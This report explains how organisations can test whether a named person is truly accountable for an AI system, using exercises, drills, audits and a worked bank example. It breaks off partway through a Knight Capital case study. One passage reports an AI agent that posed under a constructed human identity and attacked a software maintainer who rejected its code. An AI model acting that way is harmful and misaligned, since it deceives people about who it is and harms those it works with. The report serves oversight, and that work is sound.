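# Testing whether named accountability for AI outcomes works: exercises, drills, simulations and audits

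## What named accountability means and how it can be tested

Named accountability for AI means designating a particular person, in advance, to answer for what an AI system does. Laws, regulators and company policies increasingly call for it. AI systems are poor candidates for the role themselves because, Kun argues in *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025), in too many cases people cannot question them, discuss their actions with them or sanction them. Organisations usually record the designation in a chart, a register or a policy, but this record does not show whether the arrangement would work when the system fails. To test that, an organisation can talk through an invented failure, ring the person at night to see who answers, rehearse a crisis, check the records of past decisions, or study what happened in a real failure.

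A hypothetical bank uses a model to sort incoming complaints into queues. Its governance chart names someone for every role. After a software update, the model starts to file complaints about personal safety under general service, where staff take up to three weeks to reply. One complaint is from a customer whose new address the bank has sent to her violent former partner. On day nine, a call handler spots the pattern and tells her team leader, who finds the model's owner on the chart and emails him. He moved to the mortgage division in the spring and ignores the message. His successor hears of the problem on day sixteen. She did not know she owned the model, and she believes that only the IT department may switch it off. When the regulator asks some months later why the model kept running, nobody can establish which version the bank was using or who had seen the warnings.

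### Responsibility, accountability and liability

Responsibility, accountability and liability mean different things, though people often use the words interchangeably. Responsibility means doing the work. In this story, the engineers who installed the update and the staff who clear the queues are responsible for those tasks. Accountability means answering for the outcome, whoever did the work. Liability means facing legal consequences, such as a fine or damages, and the bank as a company may well be liable while one of its managers is accountable. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, draws similar distinctions in *Accountability (Principle 1.5)*, part of its AI principles, but uses "responsibility" more loosely, for a causal link between an actor and an outcome. It also cautions that the terms carry different meanings across languages and cultures.

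*No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) uses Mark Bovens's definition of accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a board, a regulator or a court. The actor must explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications that run on large language models, splits the relationship into five elements (actor, forum, standards, process and implications) and treats accountability as real only when all five are present. A test that examines only the accountable person therefore covers only part of the relationship. For example, if the bank's board never asks about the model, the model's owner has nobody to answer to until a regulator gets involved.

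Having to answer for an outcome is also different from deserving blame for it. According to *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), the person first owes reasons, and is exposed to blame only if those reasons fail. The successor at the bank might offer a justification (switching the model off would have left every complaint unsorted) or an excuse (nobody told her). The excuse matters for testing because, although it may clear her completely, it is direct evidence that the bank's arrangement did not work. An organisation that settles for finding someone to punish loses that evidence. Scapegoating is one of four recurring barriers to accountability that Nguyen and colleagues take from earlier research. The others are the diffusion of responsibility across many people, the dismissal of harms as mere bugs, and owners who claim a system's benefits while disclaiming its harms.

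### Who gets named

Rules and policies assign named accountability in different ways. In UK finance, the senior manager who runs a business area also answers for the AI used in it (Noon, *AI Governance Is Becoming a Named Accountability*, 2026). Australian government agencies appoint accountable officials for AI, and some AI developers designate an officer to oversee their safety commitments. Under pilot guidance in the Australian Government's *Accountability*, agencies should identify who is responsible for using each AI system's outputs, monitoring its performance and governing its data, and one person should not hold all three roles.

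Article 26 of the European Union's AI Act sets duties for deployers, the organisations that use a high-risk AI system, as distinct from the providers that develop it. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign human oversight to natural persons with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". A deployer with reason to think the system presents a risk must suspend its use and, without undue delay, inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. It must also keep the system's logs for at least six months. These legal duties fall on the organisation, and none of them requires it to pick one individual who answers for the outcome. On a plain reading, a rota of trained reviewers could satisfy the oversight clause even if none of them could explain the system's record to a regulator.

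The duty also does not apply yet. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, it starts on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in Annex III of the Act and on 2 August 2028 for AI connected with the products in Annex I. Most high-risk systems already in use by then will come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. For now, evidence on whether such assignments work has to come from other regimes and from deliberate tests.

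### Five conditions

Named accountability works when the accountable person is identifiable, informed in time, authorised to act, able to judge, and answerable afterwards. All five conditions must hold at once, and each has a sign of failure that an outsider can observe.

The accountable person is identifiable if the staff who might notice a problem know who it is. If two employees give different names, or name someone who has left the job, the condition is not met. Noon, who advises UK boards, lists a missing owner first among the most common gaps in governance reviews. Noon says many organisations have an AI policy but nobody who could say, without checking, who is accountable for a given system.

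A test can reveal that nobody is answerable for an AI agent's actions, but it cannot make someone answerable. Nguyen and colleagues applied a 20-question diagnostic to OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, after one such agent had attacked the maintainer of a software project for rejecting its code. They detected 17 of their 20 conditions for unaccountability. The agent, which operated under a constructed human identity, was the only actor anyone could identify. They argue that no amount of effort can achieve accountability in such a configuration unless the configuration changes. This is a single illustrative case, which they assessed themselves using their own questions and three public documents.

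Being informed in time depends on the escalation path, the route by which a warning travels from whoever notices a problem to the accountable person. The condition holds when

time to notice + time to escalate + time to decide + time to stop < time until serious harm.

The bank took nine days to notice the problem and seven more to escalate it, though the harm could happen overnight. Faster escalation would have saved at most seven of those sixteen days. The telltale sign of such delays is that the accountable person first hears of the problem from a customer, a journalist or a regulator.

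Authority to act mainly means stop authority, the recognised power to pause, restrict or withdraw the system without further approval. A manager has this control only if they are allowed to give the order and staff know how to carry it out. The authority has failed if the manager asks someone else for permission, or if the system is still running long after the order to stop it.

Ability to judge is the hardest of the five to observe from outside. The accountable person needs enough knowledge, information and time to tell a sound output from a bad one. They must also resist automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation even when other evidence contradicts it. A high approval rate is weak evidence of failure, because the model may usually be right. Testers can get a clearer sign by placing a known fault, called a seeded error, among real or realistic cases. The person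 fails if they approve it.

Afterwards, the person must be able to explain to a forum what happened, and the forum must be able to check the explanation. This requires an evidence packet, a bounded file of timestamped records from which an outsider can reconstruct one AI-influenced decision. The OECD calls for traceability of datasets, processes and decisions partly so that organisations can respond to inquiries. The bank's reply to its regulator fails this requirement because it is an account from memory with no record to support it. A deployer that keeps logs for only the six-month minimum in Article 26 may have deleted them before a late complaint arrives.

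### The design test and the operating test

*AS 2201*, the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) standard for audits of controls over financial reporting, distinguishes between testing a control's design and testing its operation. In a design test, the auditor asks whether the control would meet its objective if people with the necessary authority and competence operated it as prescribed. In an operating test, the auditor asks whether the control is running as designed and whether the person performing it has that authority and competence. The same distinction can be applied to AI with little change.

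Suppose a reviewer at the bank rereads 50 randomly chosen complaints each working day. If two or more safety complaints are in the wrong queue, the duty manager phones the accountable person within two hours, and that person decides whether to suspend the model. This control fails the design test. If one complaint in a hundred concerns safety and the model misfiles every one of them, the chance of finding two or more in a sample of 50 is about 9%. Even if everyone followed the procedure perfectly, the bank would wait eleven working days on average for the alarm. Lowering the trigger to a single misfiled safety complaint raises the daily chance to about 40% and cuts the average wait to two and a half working days.

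For the operating test, an auditor might take six months of records for the revised control and check whether the reviewer did the rereading every day, how long each phone call took to get through, and whether the person who answered still held the job and could suspend the model. The PCAOB ranks test methods by the strength of the evidence they ordinarily produce. From weakest to strongest, they are asking staff, watching them work, inspecting documents, and re-performing the control, which at the bank would mean rereading an old sample to see what the reviewer missed. Asking staff is not sufficient on its own. Testing over a longer period gives more evidence. The PCAOB also counts changes in key personnel, like the one that caused the bank's chart to fail, among the factors that affect a control's risk.

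The PCAOB also observes that auditors generally need less evidence to conclude that a control is not working than to conclude that it is. For example, if the duty manager reaches the accountable person in three attempts out of three, the true failure rate could still be as high as 63% at the 95% confidence level. After twelve successes out of twelve, it could still be as high as 22%. These figures assume the attempts are independent and alike, which is generous. A single missed call is enough to show that the path can fail. When alarms are rare, auditors also have few calls to inspect, which is one reason to stage some.

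### Kinds of test, in order of realism

The US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (2020) divides exercises into discussion-based and operations-based types. In a tabletop exercise, which is discussion-based, a facilitator presents a scenario and the players talk through the problems it raises. A drill, which is operations-based, tests a single function, and evaluators can measure the results against an established standard. A functional exercise runs several functions through a realistic scenario in real time but usually only simulates the movement of resources. A full-scale exercise actually moves them, often across several organisations. "Simulation" is a convenient word for both functional and full-scale exercises. In many of these formats, the organisers can introduce an inject, a new piece of information that forces a decision.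 FEMA lists an after-action report, a written record of what the exercise showed and what needs fixing, among the outcomes of every type.

Organisations use these terms differently. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities* (Grance, Nolan and colleagues, 2006) uses "test" only for assessing systems with quantifiable metrics. Its example is checking whether a call tree, a chain of emergency phone calls, finishes within a time limit. The same activity fits FEMA's definition of a drill. The UK Government uses "stress test" for a discussion that challenges the players' planning assumptions, whereas a bank's risk department would expect the term to mean a calculation of losses.

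FEMA's *Continuum of Exercises* ranks types of exercise by the commitment they require, from seminars at the bottom to full-scale exercises at the top. Ranking them by realism gives a slightly different order, because a drill on a live system is realistic but narrow in scope. Audits, experiments and studies of actual failures also belong on the scale.

| Kind of test | What people do | Conditions it can reach in principle |
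|---|---|---|
| Document review | An auditor reads charts, policies and job descriptions | Identifiable and authorised, on paper only |
| Tabletop exercise | Staff discuss what they would do in an invented incident | Identifiable, authorised; able to judge, in part |
| Experiment | Participants decide cases that include seeded errors | Able to judge |
| Simulation | Staff act out their response to an unfolding scenario on real or mock systems | Identifiable, informed in time, authorised, able to judge; answerable if a panel questions the players afterwards |
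| Drill | Staff perform one function for real, such as reaching the accountable person or switching the system off | Identifiable, informed in time, authorised; answerable if the drill includes retrieving records |
| Audit of operation | An auditor checks records of actual decisions over a period | Identifiable, informed in time, authorised, answerable; able to judge, through re-performance |
| Study of a real failure | Investigators reconstruct what happened | All five |

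Some of the gaps follow from the format. A tabletop exercise cannot show whether news of a failure would reach the accountable person, because the facilitator tells everyone in the room. FEMA advises reminding players that they are in a "no-fault environment", which encourages candour but removes the consequences that Bovens's definition treats as part of accountability. A drill uses real phone calls, but whoever answers seldom has to make a difficult decision. A real failure involves all five conditions under real stakes, but investigators see only the failures that come to light, and only after the harm has occurred.

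Every test result also goes out of date. Grance and colleagues recommend repeating tests and exercises periodically and after organisational changes. At the bank, that would have meant calling the person named on the chart again in the spring, when they moved to mortgages.

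## Tabletop exercises

A tabletop exercise requires little more than a room, an invented incident and at least an hour with the people who would handle a real one. Organisers usually want to know how a whole organisation would respond, but with a few changes the exercise can test whether a particular accountable person could do the job.

### Building the exercise

The organiser needs a question whose answer could be no, such as "Could the head of complaints suspend the model on a Sunday without asking anyone?" No session could fail an aim like "raise awareness of AI risk". *Technology-Enhanced Tabletop Exercises for Cybersecurity Education* (Vykopal, Čeleda and colleagues, 2026) draws lessons from 25 exercises that the team ran from Masaryk University in the Czech Republic. One lesson is that designers who relied on intuition instead of finding out what trainees needed tended to cover topics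 that interested the designers themselves.

For AI incidents, such questions can come from *AI Incident Response Guidebook* by Brennen (2026), who works at In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investor that serves US intelligence agencies. The guidebook lists nine topics that an incident policy should address. "Who makes decisions during the incident" and "who is accountable for the response" are separate items, and an exercise can reveal whether staff know who holds each role. Brown (2026), in *The Board's Role in an AI Incident*, says exercises for company boards should test what triggers escalation to the board, how its committees decide, and whether the documentation is ready.

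Participants should play their own roles. An accountability exercise needs at least the accountable person, their deputy, someone who might notice a problem and someone who can switch the system off. Inviting them can reveal problems before the exercise starts, such as that the owner named on the chart has moved to another department.

In *Building Resilience in Immature Organisations Against Cyber Crises Through Immersive Training*, Parenthoën, Castillo and colleagues (2026) describe 28 exercises with French councils, hospitals, care homes, fire services and companies. They interviewed each organisation beforehand about its structure and procedures. In the later exercises, each organisation's managers and technicians handled the same invented cyberattack from separate rooms. These exercises were simulations because the technicians worked on a simulated computer network, but much of the design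 advice also applies to tabletop discussions.

Part of that advice is that everything in the scenario should serve a purpose, because stray details lead people to investigate things that do not matter. Each inject in an accountability exercise should therefore test at least one of the five conditions. Organisers can also use a ready-made exercise on a compromised supplier from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2024), which has blanks for the organisation's name and the date.

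The French facilitators chose injects as they went along. When participants missed a problem, the facilitators moved from subtle hints to unmistakable signs. If inexperienced managers failed to pass their priorities down to the technicians, the facilitators sent the technicians a message as though it had come from the managers. This kept the training going, but in a test of accountability the managers' failure to send the message is the result, so the observer has to record it before the facilitator helps.

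The observer takes no part in the discussion and scores what people do, not how well the session seemed to go. Parenthoën and colleagues have drafted a list of observable actions to score, such as activating the crisis team in response to the severity of the incident, or asking for evidence to be preserved. They have not yet validated the list, but plan to ask outside experts whether each action represents its objective, then check whether different observers agree and whether the scores separate experts from novices. The list assigns each action to the technical or the managerial team, so an observer testing named accountability must also record which person acted.

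The after-action report lists fixes based on the observer's notes, and the group should agree on most of them before leaving the room. The National AI Centre's *Test your scenario* (2026), an Australian Government kit, reserves the last ten minutes of an hour for this. The group picks up to three governance problems and one to three actions it could realistically take in the next few months. Ten minutes may be too short, since trainees in Vykopal and colleagues' exercises consistently wanted more time to compare decisions than the schedule allowed. Without a structured discussion, they risked leaving with "no checklist or commitment to a specific next step".

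### A worked example

The hypothetical bank has replaced its complaint-sorting model with one from an outside supplier and made the head of complaints accountable for it. Six months later, it holds a one-hour tabletop exercise to find out whether the new arrangement would work. The players are the head of complaints, her deputy, a call-centre team leader and the IT operations manager. A colleague from another department facilitates, and an internal auditor observes. None of the players has seen the scenario.

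The timetable follows the Australian kit, with ten minutes for the briefing, ten for a first discussion, thirty for injects and ten to agree on actions. In the briefing, the facilitator describes a Monday morning when the supplier has just updated the model. She then asks each player to write on a card, without conferring, who is accountable for the model, who covers when that person is away, and who may switch the model off. If the players answered aloud, they might repeat what the most senior person said. In the first discussion, they explain how they would normally find out that the model was going wrong.

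| Minute | Inject | Decision it forces |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | A card for the team leader alone: a call handler has found three complaints about personal safety in the general service queue | Whom does he tell, by what means and how soon? |
| 27 | The head of complaints is on a six-hour flight and must stay silent. Without the model, every complaint will take two days longer | Does the deputy suspend the model, and does IT accept her order? |
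| 34 | The head of complaints has landed. The supplier denies any fault, cites 99% accuracy in its own tests and refuses to share them | Does she accept the supplier's word, and what would she check for herself? |
| 41 | The regulator wants to know by five o'clock why one particular complaint went to the wrong queue | Who can retrieve the records, and where are they? |

Only the team leader sees the first card, so he has to describe the escalation path before anyone else can help him. He does not have to phone anyone, so the bank still does not learn whether anyone would answer.

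The supplier's 99% figure may well be true, but it can still mislead. If one complaint in a hundred concerns personal safety, a model that misfiles every one of them and sorts all the others correctly is 99% accurate. The head of complaints should ask how accurate the model is on safety complaints alone, or have someone reread a batch of the complaints it has just sorted. The supplier's refusal is realistic too. *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, The Future Society's report on an expert discussion in London in December 2025, says that confidentiality clauses typically prevent the companies that build and use an AI system from seeing one another's data. Each of them can then plausibly blame another.

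*Assessment in Team Problem-Solving Exercises in Computing Education* (Švábenský, Vykopal and colleagues, 2026) graded teams' written communication on a three-step scale: 2 if the team met a criterion, 1 if it partly did and 0 if it did not. The auditor can score the five conditions on the same scale, which might look like this.

| Condition | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiable | All cards name the same accountable person and deputy | All name the same accountable person but not the same deputy | The cards name different accountable people, or someone who has left the post |
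| Informed in time | The team leader would phone at once, and knows whom to try next | He knows whom to phone but has no fallback | He would send an email and wait, or does not know whom to tell |
| Authorised to act | The deputy decides alone, IT accepts, and someone can point to the written authority | The deputy decides and IT accepts, but nobody knows where the authority is written down | The deputy asks for permission, or IT refuses |
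| Able to judge | The head of complaints sees that 99% proves nothing about safety complaints | She doubts the supplier but cannot say what would settle the matter | She accepts the supplier's assurance |
| Answerable afterwards | The group knows which records it needs, who holds them and how long retrieval takes | The group knows that records exist but not who holds them | The group would explain from memory |

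Suppose three cards name the head of complaints and the IT manager's card names the supplier, which scores 0. The team leader would phone the head of complaints and then her deputy (2). The deputy is willing to suspend the model, but the IT manager says he would want a director's approval (0). The head of complaints spots the trap (2). Everyone believes logs exist, but nobody knows whether the bank or the supplier keeps them (1).

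All five conditions have to hold at once, so the auditor should not add up the scores. A total of five out of ten would hide the two zeros that matter most. The head of complaints judged the evidence well, so the auditor should not conclude that she failed. In a real failure, the model would still have kept running while the IT manager looked for a director.

The after-action report gives each fix an owner and a deadline. The chief operating officer will confirm in writing by Friday that the head of complaints and her deputy may each suspend the model without further approval. The IT manager will write out the steps for suspending the model by the end of the month. The deputy will find out who holds the logs and, if the supplier does, ask for access to them. The next exercise opens with those three items.

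If the bank can spare a second observer, the two should score separately and then compare notes. Švábenský and colleagues found that two instructors who independently graded emails written by teams during exercises differed on about 10% of scores, and never by more than one step. Observers will probably agree less often when they score a live conversation instead of written records.

### CISA's two AI exercises

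On 13 June 2024, CISA held the US federal government's first tabletop exercise with the private sector on AI security incidents. More than 50 AI experts met for four hours at a Microsoft building in Reston, Virginia. They came from companies including Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia, Amazon Web Services and Palantir, and from agencies such as the FBI and the National Security Agency. CyberScoop (2024) reported that cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand observed. The participants worked through how their organisations would share information and coordinate a response to a cybersecurity incident involving an AI-enabled system.

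Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training AI models, hosted the second exercise later that year. This time the participants included critical infrastructure operators that were adopting AI, and they tested a draft playbook for handling AI incidents jointly. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* lists four main objectives for the two exercises. Two concern information sharing between companies and governments. The other two are to examine how companies respond to a multi-stage AI incident and to find weaknesses in industry and government response plans.

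In January 2025, CISA published the finished document as the *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*. About 150 specialists had taken part across the two exercises. The playbook explains how companies can voluntarily share information about AI incidents and vulnerabilities, and what CISA may do with it. A tabletop exercise is a sensible way to test a draft on the people who will have to use it.

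The exercises were not designed to test individuals. Before a company can share information about an incident, someone inside it must notice the problem, tell the right person and get permission to disclose it. CISA's objectives did not include checking whether the right person exists, hears in time or has the authority to stop the system. A company could have sent an able security specialist to Reston and contributed a great deal to the playbook while having nobody with the authority to stop its own models.

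The scenarios also covered only part of what goes wrong with AI. A 2021 analysis of 169 publicly reported incidents, which Brennen cites, found no attacker in 95% of them. The incidents date from 1988 to 2021, so the proportion may have changed since, particularly as criminals and governments have taken up AI. But the bank's failure also involved no attacker. A routine update went wrong, and no security team would have had a reason to look. Brown, who works at Microsoft advising financial firms on security, warns that many boards expect AI incidents to look like cyberattacks and may rehearse for the wrong event.

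### The Australian kit

The National AI Centre aims its kit at businesses and other organisations whose leaders may know little about AI. The kit contains three scenarios: a chatbot that starts to mislead customers, a recruitment tool that may be discriminating against applicants, and a grant application in which generative AI has inserted inaccurate claims and citations. "Unclear accountability" comes first on the kit's list of common governance challenges. In every scenario, the facilitator asks the group to consider who is accountable. The facilitator does not need to be senior or an expert.

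Its most useful instruction for testing accountability is that when someone says "we would check the policy", the facilitator should ask which policy, who owns it and where it is recorded. People who answer vaguely can seldom name the owner.

The kit involves only discussion and has no scoring. The facilitator tells participants that the session is "about learning, not assessment", and steers the conversation away from individual actions towards systems and decision-making. The kit recommends three to five people, including the facilitator, but does not require the accountable person to be one of them. A group might therefore agree that the head of human resources answers for the recruitment tool and record this as a success, even though that person has never heard of the tool.

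An organisation can close that gap and keep the no-blame rule by requiring the accountable person to attend, and by recording whether that person knew of the role and had the authority to carry it out. Not knowing of the role or lacking the authority is a fault in the arrangement, and the report can describe it that way.

### Plans that exist on paper

The Future Society's report lists "Response capacity exists on paper only" among its ten headline findings. It says that many organisations have plans for AI incidents, but that these plans are often untested and cut off from daily operations. Staff may never have been trained, or may have been trained so long ago that they have forgotten what they learned or the procedures have become obsolete. Organisations may never have tested their communication channels under realistic conditions. In aviation and nuclear power, by contrast, exercises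 are mandatory and routine. The report also warns that uncertainty about who has authority wastes time in a crisis. The IT manager's answer exposed this uncertainty at the hypothetical bank.

The finding rests on what 36 experts said in a single closed session, not on a count or inspection of plans. The experts came from 12 countries and included staff of AI companies and national AI safety institutes. The session was part of the Athens Roundtable on AI and the Rule of Law, an annual event held that year in London. The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, transcribed, anonymised and analysed the discussion. It presents the results as ideas that attracted notable support, not as a consensus.

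These people were well placed to know, and their account is plausible. They had also come to a session about improving preparedness, so they were more likely than most to think it poor. Their judgement is a good reason to test a plan, but it cannot establish what share of plans would fail. Surveys of how many organisations hold exercises are better suited to that.

### What the research has measured

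Most of the detailed research on tabletop performance published in 2026 comes from one group at Masaryk University and its partners. It covers cybersecurity exercises, and nearly all the participants were students. They played the incident response team of an invented organisation for about 90 minutes, using simulated email and simplified technical tools, and the software recorded every action.

Borchers, Švábenský and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Analytics of Cybersecurity Crisis Preparation Exercises*, analysed 23 teams with 76 members across five exercises in the Czech Republic and Estonia. They measured success by whether a team completed each of up to 18 milestones, such as blocking a suspicious internet address, and tested whether teams did better when they were thinking at the level the task required. Coders graded each team's emails on Bloom's taxonomy, an educational scale that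 ranks mental work by difficulty, from remembering facts to creating something new. The researchers then compared the highest level in a team's emails with the level the milestone demanded.

Each step of mismatch, on a scale from 0 to 2, was associated with about 35% lower odds of completing the milestone. For a team with an even chance of success, one step would lower that chance to about 39%. Once the researchers accounted for mismatch, how advanced a team's thinking was made no clear difference. For exercise designers, this suggests helping people do the kind of reasoning a decision needs rather than adding harder injects.

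The effect was small, however. The level of thinking and the mismatch together explained about 4% of the variation in success, while lasting differences between teams accounted for about a fifth. The researchers also gave the largest mismatch score to every milestone for which a team had sent no email (a fifth of the total), so part of the link may reflect whether teams wrote to anyone at all. The study is also correlational, so stronger teams may have been better at both.

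A statistical model based on the wording of the messages and the record of actions predicted success much better than one that used only counts of the thinking levels. Given one completed and one missed milestone, it ranked the completed one higher about 80% of the time, against 54% for the other model. Because it used messages and actions from the run-up to each milestone, an instructor could use it to spot a team in difficulty, but an organisation could not use it to decide beforehand whom to make accountable.

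Švábenský and colleagues used data from the same 23 teams, so their study is not independent confirmation. They compared ways of scoring two of the exercises automatically. A method that grouped teams by the similarity of their actions agreed reasonably well with instructors' scores. In a phishing exercise, it set apart the only two of ten teams that succeeded, which were also the only two that followed the whole response procedure. Language models did worse at grading the emails. GPT-4o's grades matched the instructors' hardly better than chance. GPT-5.2's grades were considerably closer, but not close enough for it to replace instructors, though newer models may do better. The researchers deliberately measured the success of teams, not individuals.

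Evidence on how to run a session is broader but weaker. Vykopal and colleagues base their 24 lessons on questionnaires and on focus groups with eight instructors. They report 743 trainees, but this total appears to count many students several times, since one course ran four of the exercises each year. In their experience, teams of three work best, because two people may lack a range of views and some members of larger groups stop contributing. They also found that a discussion loses its value without a facilitator who can draw out disagreement and slow down a group that agrees too quickly. They did not measure whether trainees performed better later.

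It is unclear how long a tabletop exercise should be. Parenthoën and colleagues, who worked with real organisations, found half a day much too short, mainly because participants needed time to learn the simulated network, but they could not get senior managers together for longer. A discussion-only exercise has no software to learn, so an hour is easier to justify. However, Vykopal and colleagues also describe six ransomware exercises, lasting 20 to 70 minutes each and involving 90 decision-makers in total, which participants found valuable but too short.

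None of this research measured whether a named individual could carry out an accountable role, so the case for using tabletop exercises to test accountability has to rest mostly on argument. The research does support a few design choices, such as small groups, an active facilitator and a long debriefing.

### The objection that talk is not action

Participants in a tabletop exercise can easily say "I would switch it off" because nobody has been woken at three in the morning, no customer is losing a service, and their jobs do not depend on the answer. An exercise that goes smoothly may even do harm if the organisation treats the report as proof that it is ready.

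This is a sound objection to relying on good results, but a much weaker one to relying on bad results. If the deputy and the IT manager disagree at the table about who may suspend the model, they are unlikely to agree in the middle of the night. If people cannot describe the plan in calm conditions, with colleagues there to prompt them, the organisation has found a definite problem in an hour. A good result shows only that people know the plan, not that they would follow it in a real emergency.

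Small exercises are also easier to repeat. The bank's exercise takes six people one hour, plus preparation, whereas the full French format occupies an organisation's technicians for about seven hours and its managers for part of that time. Accountability arrangements often fail unnoticed when somebody changes jobs or a supplier changes a contract. If a failure is equally likely at any point in the year and the next exercise always reveals it, it goes undiscovered for an average of six months with annual exercises and about six weeks with quarterly ones. Vykopal and colleagues found that running an existing scenario again took little extra work, though a bank that reuses one should change the injects so that players cannot repeat last quarter's answers.

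Discussion can produce a list of specific claims to check, but even frequent discussion cannot show that a phone will ring or that a system will stop. The team leader said he would phone the head of complaints, so someone can ask him to do it on a Sunday, without warning. Once the IT manager has written out the steps for suspending the model, someone can time him as he follows them. Once the deputy has found out who keeps the logs, she can ask for the record of one complaint and check what she receives.

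## Live drills of contact, shutdown and record retrieval

Drills can check three of the unchecked claims from the bank's tabletop exercise: that staff can reach the accountable person, carry out an order to stop the system, and retrieve the records that explain a decision. The organisation should set a pass mark for each drill in advance, or it will be tempted to accept whatever result it gets.

### The contact drill

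A bank's internal auditor phones the call centre's night supervisor at 2:10 on a Sunday morning, on a date only she knows in advance. She asks him to report a fault in the complaint-sorting model to whoever is accountable for the model, but gives him no name or number. He has to find out who that is, phone them and begin with the words "this is a drill". Whoever answers must say whether they may suspend the model without asking anyone, and then open the screen they would use to examine the fault. The second step is needed because someone can answer the phone while hours away from a laptop. If nobody answers within ten minutes, the supervisor tries the deputy.

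The auditor measures the time from her request to a live conversation with someone who has the authority to stop the system. Voicemails and messages marked as delivered do not count. The bank sets the pass mark at 30 minutes, based on how quickly a misfiled complaint could lead to harm.

Firms that trade by algorithm in Europe already have a similar duty. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (European Commission, 2017) requires them to test their contact procedures periodically, including those for outside trading hours, so that staff with enough authority can reach each other in time in an emergency. Busy services can also run unannounced tests. *Unannounced Drills Using Patient Actors to Evaluate Health Care Facility Readiness* (Kyaw, Foote and colleagues, 2026) reports 73 drills in US emergency departments, clinics and urgent care centres, in which actors posed as patients with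 suspected infectious diseases.

Before the 2024 Olympics, the 44-physician anaesthesia and intensive care department of a hospital near Paris tested its alerts through a messaging group. Lamamri, David and colleagues (2025), in *Ciltius, Altius, Fortius! Our Olympic games*, report that more than 80% responded by day, enough to assemble reinforcements within half an hour, but only 3%, or about one person, responded at night. The others had their phones on silent, and the hospital's alert systems could not override the setting. The letter does not give the number of tests, but a gap this large is unlikely to be chance.

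The result also shows the weakness of relying on deputies. If three people each independently answer half of all calls, at least one will answer 87.5% of the time. If all three phones are on silent and each person has only a 3% chance of answering, the figure is about 9%. Adding a fourth name would hardly help, but a duty phone that always rings, carried by someone the bank pays to be on call, would help much more.

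Having someone's phone number does not ensure that they can be reached, even in working hours. *Direct phone communication to primary care physician to plan discharge from hospital* describes hospital doctors who tried to call their patients' own physicians. First calls succeeded 50% of the time, second calls 48% and third calls 31%. At those rates, about 18% of physicians would still not have been reached after three attempts. In 42% of cases, some of the calls went through only after the patient had left hospital, which an auditor timing the calls would score as a failure.

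An organisation's usual messaging system may fail along with the AI system, for example if both run on the same cloud service. *When disaster strikes*, a survey of Norwegian emergency primary care centres, found that 59.4% planned to recall staff by phoning them one at a time and only 17.2% had plans for losing mobile phone and internet service. An organisation can run every second or third drill without using its normal messaging system.

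### The shutdown drill

In a shutdown drill, the accountable person orders a pause and staff carry it out, on the live system or on a copy. An observer should separately time how long it takes to detect the problem, reach the accountable person, make the decision and carry it out, because delays at each step have different remedies, and faster software won't help if the accountable person hesitates.

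Four fairly reliable steps can make an unreliable chain. If each works within its time limit 90% of the time, and the steps are independent, all four work

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66

of the time, or about two times in three. Making one step perfect raises the figure only to 73%. For the whole chain to work 90% of the time, each step would have to work about 97.4% of the time.

The steps are probably not independent. A holiday weekend can make the owner unavailable and leave the review desk and the IT team short-staffed at the same time. If each step still works 90% of the time, the chance that all four work is between 60%, if no two steps ever fail together, and 90%, if they always fail together. Testing the steps on four different days cannot show where in that range the organisation falls, so at least some drills should run all four steps in a single exercise.

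The bank's drill begins when the auditor places a dummy complaint about personal safety in the general service queue. The bank has set a limit of three and a half hours for the four steps combined.

| Step | Clock runs from | Clock runs until | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | The dummy complaint enters the wrong queue | A member of staff flags it | 120 min | 70 min |
| Reaching the owner | Staff flag the complaint | Someone with stop authority is on the line | 30 min | 18 min |
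| Decision | That conversation begins | The owner gives a clear order | 30 min | 12 min |
| Execution | The owner gives the order | A second dummy complaint goes to a human sorter instead of the model | 30 min | 95 min |

The total is 195 minutes, within the limit of 210, but the bank should still fail the drill. Execution took more than three times its allowance, and the chain met its overall limit only because detection happened to be quick. If the first three steps had used their full allowances, the model would have run for 275 minutes. Execution was slow because the IT operator on duty had permission to suspend the test copy but not the live model, and had to wake a colleague who could.

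A drill on the copy would have missed that fault. Copies are safer and good for teaching people the steps, but their passwords, permissions and connections often differ from those of the live system. The last row of the table also defines "stopped" by where a new complaint goes, because pressing a button might still leave part of the service using the model's old output, or a second copy of the model running.

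Stopping the model does not correct complaints it has already misfiled. Algorithmic trading has a similar problem with orders that a firm has already sent to the market. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, expects firms to set out what happens to outstanding orders when someone activates a kill switch, a control that halts trading (PRA, 2018). The bank's drill should end only when someone has produced a list of every complaint the model sorted since its last update and begun to reread them.

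### Knight Capital

Algorithmic trading has the longest public record on stopping automated systems, and its best-known failure happened at Knight Capital, a US broker. Knight's order router was ordinary automated software, not AI, but staff faced a problem that AI operators also face. A fast system was doing damage and they did not understand why. The US Securities and Exchange Commission described the failure in a settlement order, which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

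According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician installed new code on only seven of the router's eight servers in July 2012. The eighth still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new software reused a setting that switched this old code back on. When the market opened on 1 August, the server did not detect that Knight had already filled its customers' requests and kept sending orders. In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades. Knight lost over $460 million.

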